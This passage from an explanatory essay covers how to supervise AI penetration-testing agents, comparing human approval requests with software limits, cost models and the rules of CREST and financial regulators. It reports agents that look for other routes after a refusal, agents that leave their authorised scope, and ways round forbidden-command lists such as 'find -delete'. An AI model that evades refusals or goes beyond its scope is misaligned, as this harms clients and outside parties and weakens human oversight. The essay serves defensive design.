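Most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, with less information than other designs provide, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not contain enough information for a sound decision. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the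 file contains.

Penetration testers often can't tell from a command what it will do, because many exploits are scripts. A request to run `python3 exploit.py 192.0.2.10` shows an authorised address, but the script may contact other machines, delete files or crash the service. To check, the reviewer would have to read and understand the script, which could take several minutes, and the agent may have another one ready soon afterwards.

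People object more often when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run individual commands but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of that difference is unrelated to safety, because a plan contains more to disagree with and users often reject one to redirect the agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to their code were also less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though they may just be more careful people.

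Many users avoid frequent approval requests by switching some or all of them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users do so more often.

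Experienced users may still be supervising, however. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which they also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, which is also how Yu and colleagues' testers imposed most of their limits. But a short command, such as a scan of the wrong network, may finish before they notice it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval is not a reliable sign of trust in the agent, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep the work moving.

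A refusal does not always stop the agent either, because agents tend to look for another route, as the same study points out. If a tester refuses a scan of the payroll server without explaining why, the agent may next ask to read that server's address book through a different machine, and the tester has to catch that request too.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several ways to keep reviewers alert. A harness could add small obstacles that make people engage with a request, or flag approvals that look careless. An organisation could rotate reviewers between tasks and make sure they have the expertise to judge the requests. These ideas are sensible, but they need testing on people who review real attacks.

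A security team could start by measuring its own reviewers the way Anthropic measured its testers. The harness would occasionally show a reviewer an out-of-scope command, record the answer, and never run the command. If a reviewer refused all 20 such commands, the team could be 95% confident that the reviewer's true rate of catching them was at least 86% (because 0.86^20 is about 0.05). If the reviewer approved most of them, the team would discover the problem before an agent proposed a real out-of-scope command.

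## Which actions should need approval, and which limits belong in software?

The harness should enforce any limit that the tester can state exactly before the test, such as a list of addresses. It should require human approval only for actions that could do serious damage or that the authorisation doesn't clearly cover. This division weighs the burden of each approval request against the harm it can prevent, but not everyone in the field accepts it.

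### Three positions on autonomy

Al-Sinani and Mitchell favour approving every command, because written rules did not control PenTest2.0's agent. Approving every command takes a lot of skilled labour, which is scarce. Al-Sinani, Mitchell and Al-Hosni cite an estimate of nearly 4.8 million unfilled security jobs worldwide in 2023 and 2024. An agent that needs a tester's attention on every turn does little to relieve that shortage.

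Others would let the agent run freely within technical limits. *RapidPen* (Nakatani, 2025) describes a system that starts with a single IP address and tries to open a shell on the target with no person involved. Each run on one HackTheBox practice machine took 200 to 400 seconds and cost about $0.30 to $0.60. The system succeeded in 60% of runs when it could reuse records of earlier successful attacks. Nakatani argues that such a system lets organisations without a security team find critical vulnerabilities quickly and frees experts from repetitive work.

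If a RapidPen run had 30 commands and a reviewer spent eight seconds on each, as Yan's participants did on average, approving every command would add four minutes and roughly double the length of the run. A penetration test can usually wait that long. An organisation without a security team may also have nobody who would notice if the agent crashed a server.

Many security experts also oppose routine approval for company agents in general. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its coverage of the Black Hat conference in August, notes that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands and that human approval isn't always advisable. In an IT-Online article, Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4 Africa argues that a person can't effectively supervise an agent working at machine speed, and that people should design the system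 and its limits instead of taking part in every transaction.

Some of these arguments concern defence, where delay is more dangerous than in testing because a defender has to keep up with an intruder. A tester normally chooses the pace. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer, who called a human in the loop "just too slow" against an attack by agents.

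A third option is to require approval only for actions that are risky or hard to undo. Cisco's *What Is AI Agent Security* recommends explicit approval for critical or irreversible operations, such as financial transfers and changes to a system's configuration. This is harder to apply in a penetration test, where almost every step is an attack and many could count as risky. The harness needs a way to determine which steps require approval.

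### When is it worth asking?

Asking for approval is worthwhile when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action does harm, *L* is the loss if it does, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and *c* is the cost of asking.

If the harness runs an action without asking for approval, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of harm and *L* is the resulting loss. Asking adds a review burden *c*, but the reviewer catches the harm with probability *q*, so the expected loss becomes *c* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*. Asking reduces the expected loss if *q* × *p* × *L* is more than *c*.

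Suppose an agent proposes an exploit that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing a client's order database, and a crash would cost $50,000. The reviewer catches half of all harmful actions and spends a minute, worth $1, on each request. Requiring approval prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $25, which is more than the $1 it costs, so the harness should require it.

Now suppose the agent is about to fetch a page from a test website, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 loss. With the same reviewer, requiring approval would prevent an average loss of half a cent, so the harness should allow the fetch without approval.

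The numbers are invented, and a real team would have to guess *p* and *L*. Rough guesses may be good enough, because the benefits in these two cases differ by a factor of 5,000. Even if each benefit were wrong by a factor of ten, the decisions would be the same.

The assumption that testers catch half of all harmful actions may be optimistic. Those in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, a request about the exploit would prevent an average loss of $6.80, which is still more than the $1 it costs.

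There is less reason to ask a person for approval if an automatic check comes first. The classifier in that experiment missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and people refused only about 5% of the ones it missed. If the exploit had to pass an equally good classifier before the harness asked a person, asking would prevent an average loss of about 28 cents. Professional testers may do much better than the people in that experiment, but a reviewer who comes after an automatic check can help only by catching what the check misses.

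The rule also leaves out the cost of wrong refusals. If a reviewer refuses 2% of harmless commands and each refusal loses $20 worth of testing, asking costs another 40 cents on average. That hardly matters for the exploit, but it is another reason not to ask about harmless requests.

The rule should not determine whether an agent may leave the scope. Scanning another company's server may do no damage, so *p* × *L* could be tiny, but the scan may still be illegal and the tester can't authorise it.

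### The hidden cost of a request

Each request can also make the reviewer less attentive to later ones. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals fell from about 17% to about 5%. The same fall here would cut the average loss prevented by asking about the exploit from $8.50 to $2.50.

The next table shows what happens if *q* starts at 0.5 and falls by 1% of its current value with each request. The rate is invented, and a real reviewer would recover after a break.

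| Requests already seen | Chance of catching a harmful action (*q*) | Average loss prevented by asking about the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | $25.00 |
| 50 | 0.303 | $15.13 |
| 100 | 0.183 | $9.15 |
| 300 | 0.025 | $1.23 |

A pointless request then costs more than the $1 for the minute it takes to read. If ten requests as important as the one about the exploit are still to come, and each prevents an average loss of $25, their total value is $250. One extra request before them reduces that value by 1%, or $2.50, so the extra request costs $3.50 in all.

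A team that approves every command may therefore weaken its protection against the few high-risk ones. It could instead limit approval requests, perhaps to 20 per session, and use them for the actions with the highest *p* × *L*. Once the limit was reached, the harness would have to hold any further high-risk actions until the next session, because otherwise they would run without review.

### Limits that software enforces better

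Software is better than a person at applying an exact rule to every command. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, argues in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) that such limits should come with the platform. Wang's list includes isolated environments for running tools, short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, rules that the software enforces while the agent runs, and full logs.

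The most important limit in a penetration test is the list of permitted addresses. A program can compare address ranges to catch every scan that is only partly in scope, such as the `192.0.2.0/24` example that a reviewer might miss.

Checking the text of a command is not enough, though. A machine's name in the command can point to a different address tomorrow. A website may redirect the agent to another company's login page, and a script may contact machines that the command doesn't mention.

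A firewall between the agent and the network closes most of these gaps because it checks traffic regardless of which program sent it. It can't distinguish two websites that share an address, as sites at the same hosting company often do. Web tests therefore also need a proxy, a program that relays web requests and can check each site's name. The 2026 intrusions showed that the block also has to cover connections from machines the agent has broken into.

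The tester should check the block before the test starts, since Anthropic and Irregular both believed their exercises were offline. The harness can try to reach an outside server that the tester controls, from both the agent's machine and the practice targets, and cancel the test if any attempt succeeds. The firewall should run on a separate machine, because an agent with root access to its own machine could switch off a firewall there.

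Capping login attempts prevents repeated logins from locking accounts. If the client locks an account after five failures, a cap of three lets an employee mistype the password once without being locked out. The harness has to add up each account's failures across all services. It can also limit requests per second and stop the test when the permitted hours end.

A spending cap ends a run that has become unusually expensive. In Henke's tests of AutoPentest, one run cost $41.10 and the other nine averaged $6.12. A cap at twice that average would have ended the expensive run at less than a third of its final cost. It might also end a run that is slow but making progress, so the harness could pause the run at the cap and ask the tester whether to continue.

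Restricted accounts limit the damage a careless command can do. The agent can work from an ordinary account on a disposable virtual machine, with credentials that expire when the test ends. These limits protect the tester's systems and other clients' data. They protect the target less, because the test may aim to gain root access there, so the client should take a backup first.

The harness should also check for repeated commands, because it can compare a command with hundreds of earlier ones more reliably than a person can. When it can't determine whether a retry is justified, it can alert the tester, as the loop detector described earlier does.

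### Why a list of forbidden commands is weak

PenTest2.0's harness used a list of forbidden commands, which is a much weaker control than a list of permitted addresses because the harness will run any command the tester forgot to forbid. Forgetting to list a permitted address causes a delay at worst, because the harness blocks that address.

A tester who lists forbidden commands is bound to forget some, because there are usually many ways to achieve the same effect. Suppose the list forbids `rm -r /srv/data`, which deletes a folder. The command `find /srv/data -delete` also deletes it, and so can a short Python script with a harmless name. The agent could also destroy the data by emptying every file instead of deleting it.

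An agent can find these alternatives without trying to evade the list. It may only be trying to finish its task after a refusal, as Claude was in most of the cases that Anthropic described as persistence.

Broader entries catch more of the alternatives but also block legitimate work. A rule against every use of `rm` would stop the agent from removing the files it uploaded during the test, which it should do before finishing. A list of permitted commands would be safer and might suit a test that only scans for open ports. But it would be too narrow for most penetration tests, because exploits often need new scripts.

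A short list of forbidden commands still makes sense as an easy defence against known accidents, such as compressing an entire filesystem. For anything more serious, it is better to limit what any command can do. For example, if the agent only needs to show that it can read a database, the client can give it a read-only account.

### What still needs a person

Some decisions depend on facts that nobody could have put into a rule before the test. These include decisions about changes of scope, destructive steps, unclear authorisation and repeated failure.

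**Changes of scope.** The tester usually can't widen the scope, so an "allow" button in the tester's window is the wrong control. The harness should keep the permitted addresses in a file that the agent can't edit, and change them only after the tester has entered a new written authorisation. One of Yu and colleagues' testers chose an out-of-scope network from the agent's options, and a fixed list would have blocked it.

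**Destructive steps.** Deleting data, changing a password or running an exploit that may crash a service should need approval even when the target is in scope. The best approver may be someone who works for the client, because the tester may not know that a server is about to run the monthly payroll. A reviewer can also suggest a safer way to prove the same weakness. For example, to show that a website's files can be changed, the agent could create an empty file with an agreed name instead of replacing the front page.

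An action should need approval when it is unclear whether the client has authorised it. Suppose an agent finds a password for the client's account at an outside storage company. The client owns the account but not the servers, and the signed scope mentions neither. No program can decide what the client meant, so the agent should leave the account alone until someone with authority has approved its use and, if necessary, the storage company has agreed. Software that enforces the list of permitted addresses will block the storage company's servers even if the agent doesn't notice the problem.

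When an agent is stuck after repeated failures, the harness should show the tester what the agent has tried and ask what to try next, instead of asking for approval. The tester may know that the service was restarted five minutes ago, or that the client mentioned a second login page.

Requests alone will miss some problems, since Yu and colleagues' testers set most of their limits without being asked. The tester therefore also needs a way to stop the agent immediately and a live view of its actions, including attempts the harness has blocked. Twenty blocked connections to the same unauthorised network would suggest that the agent has misunderstood its task.

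### A usable approval request

An approval request should contain the facts a reviewer needs to decide, for example, whether the agent may attack the file-transfer service on the laboratory machine at 192.0.2.10 again.

| Part of the request | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Exact command | `python3 ftp_exploit.py 192.0.2.10 21`, with the script's full text attached |
| Target | The file-transfer service on 192.0.2.10, which the client calls the warehouse server |
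| In scope? | Yes. The address is on the signed list, which allows exploits that may crash a service only between midnight and 6 a.m. It is now 1:40 a.m. |
| Already tried | A guest login on turn 6, which the server refused. The same exploit on turn 9, after which the connection dropped. |
| How to undo it | If the service crashes, the client's administrator has to restart it, which takes about ten minutes. Transfers in progress may be lost. |

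The command looks acceptable on its own, since the address and time are both authorised. But judging from the record of the agent's earlier actions, the first attempt may have crashed the service. A sensible reviewer would reject the command and tell the agent to check whether the service still responds.

The harness should fill in as much of the approval request as possible from its own records, because the model's account may be wrong. In Anthropic's test, an automated monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's reasoning. PenTest2.0 shows that the harness's records can be wrong too, so the request should include the raw output of the earlier attempt, and the harness should enter "unknown" where it has no evidence.

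An approval should cover one run of one exact command. If the agent edits `ftp_exploit.py` after approval, the command that runs it will look the same but do something different. The harness can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved file (a short code that changes if the file does) and asking for approval again if the fingerprint no longer matches. If nobody answers, the command should not run. If a reviewer refuses, the harness should pass on the reason so that the agent can use it to decide what to do next.

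A detailed request takes longer to read, but the extra time can easily be worth its cost. For the exploit that threatened the order database, *p* × *L* is $50, so an extra minute of reading, at $1, is worthwhile if the added detail raises the reviewer's chance of catching a harmful action by more than two percentage points. Nobody seems to have tested whether a request like this one has that effect in penetration testing.

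### What professional bodies and regulators require

Companies that test banks rarely let AI act alone. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November 2026 study by CREST, an international body that accredits security companies. The study covers threat-led penetration testing, which imitates the attackers most likely to threaten a particular organisation, and focuses on financial services. It drew on responses from 26 providers and two industry discussions.

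Of these providers, 81% used AI beyond experimentation, most often for reporting and assessment. Eleven regulated providers answered questions about who may carry out actions, and none of them allowed AI to perform testing activities autonomously, though one commercial provider did. Even if 24% of all regulated providers allowed it, a random sample this small would include none that did about 5% of the time.

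The finding doesn't show that these companies approve every command. A provider could forbid autonomous testing and still let an agent run a series of scans while a tester watches. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, an earlier 2026 survey of the wider industry, found that 9% used autonomous, agent-based testing.

In the November study, 62% of the providers surveyed said autonomous testing actions need the client's explicit approval, and 92% said the same about sending client information to an outside AI service. A client can give both kinds of approval in the contract before the test begins, so neither figure is evidence that every command should need approval.

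According to Pogorelec, network restrictions, access permissions, monitoring and stop conditions can help contain an AI system that behaves unexpectedly. Providers also need to keep records of automated actions and testers' interventions.

Approval can also distort the result of a threat-led test, which measures how well an organisation detects and responds to an attack. If the attack pauses for 20 minutes while the agent waits for approval, the defenders gain time that a real intruder might not have given them. CREST's report recommends recording such changes in the conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions. In the decision rule, *c* is higher for these tests because it includes the loss of realism as well as the reviewer's time.

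CREST has also begun to accredit companies for their use of AI in ordinary penetration tests. It opened applications on July 28, with one addition to its standards covering a company's general use of AI and another covering penetration testing (Simpson, 2026). CREST's website describes the aim as using AI in a ["controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way"]. That wording requires supervision but doesn't specify whether a person has to approve each command.

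The accreditation is optional, but CREST can enforce it through its complaints and disciplinary procedures (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). The first ten companies had received it by early September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). CREST plans further requirements for the use of AI in threat-led tests.

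Older rules mostly concern the people in charge. NIST's 2008 guide requires specific permission to depart from the plan. It predates language-model agents, but the requirement applies equally when an agent proposes the departure. NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard*, which governs Britain's CHECK scheme for testing government and other important systems, requires an NCSC-approved team leader to lead the test.

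Financial regulators go further. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a scheme that uses certified specialists in defined roles. British regulators have used it since 2014 to assess the resilience of important financial firms. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 and requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led tests, normally at least every three years. Under supplementary rules from 2025, an outside attack team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with at least two years each. A control team inside the firm manages the test.

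An agent can't fill these roles, so a bank can't meet the European requirement by running something like RapidPen unattended. But the staffing rules don't specify which commands the manager has to approve. A manager could follow them and still let an agent run routine scans without approval, if the firm's control team had accepted the risk.
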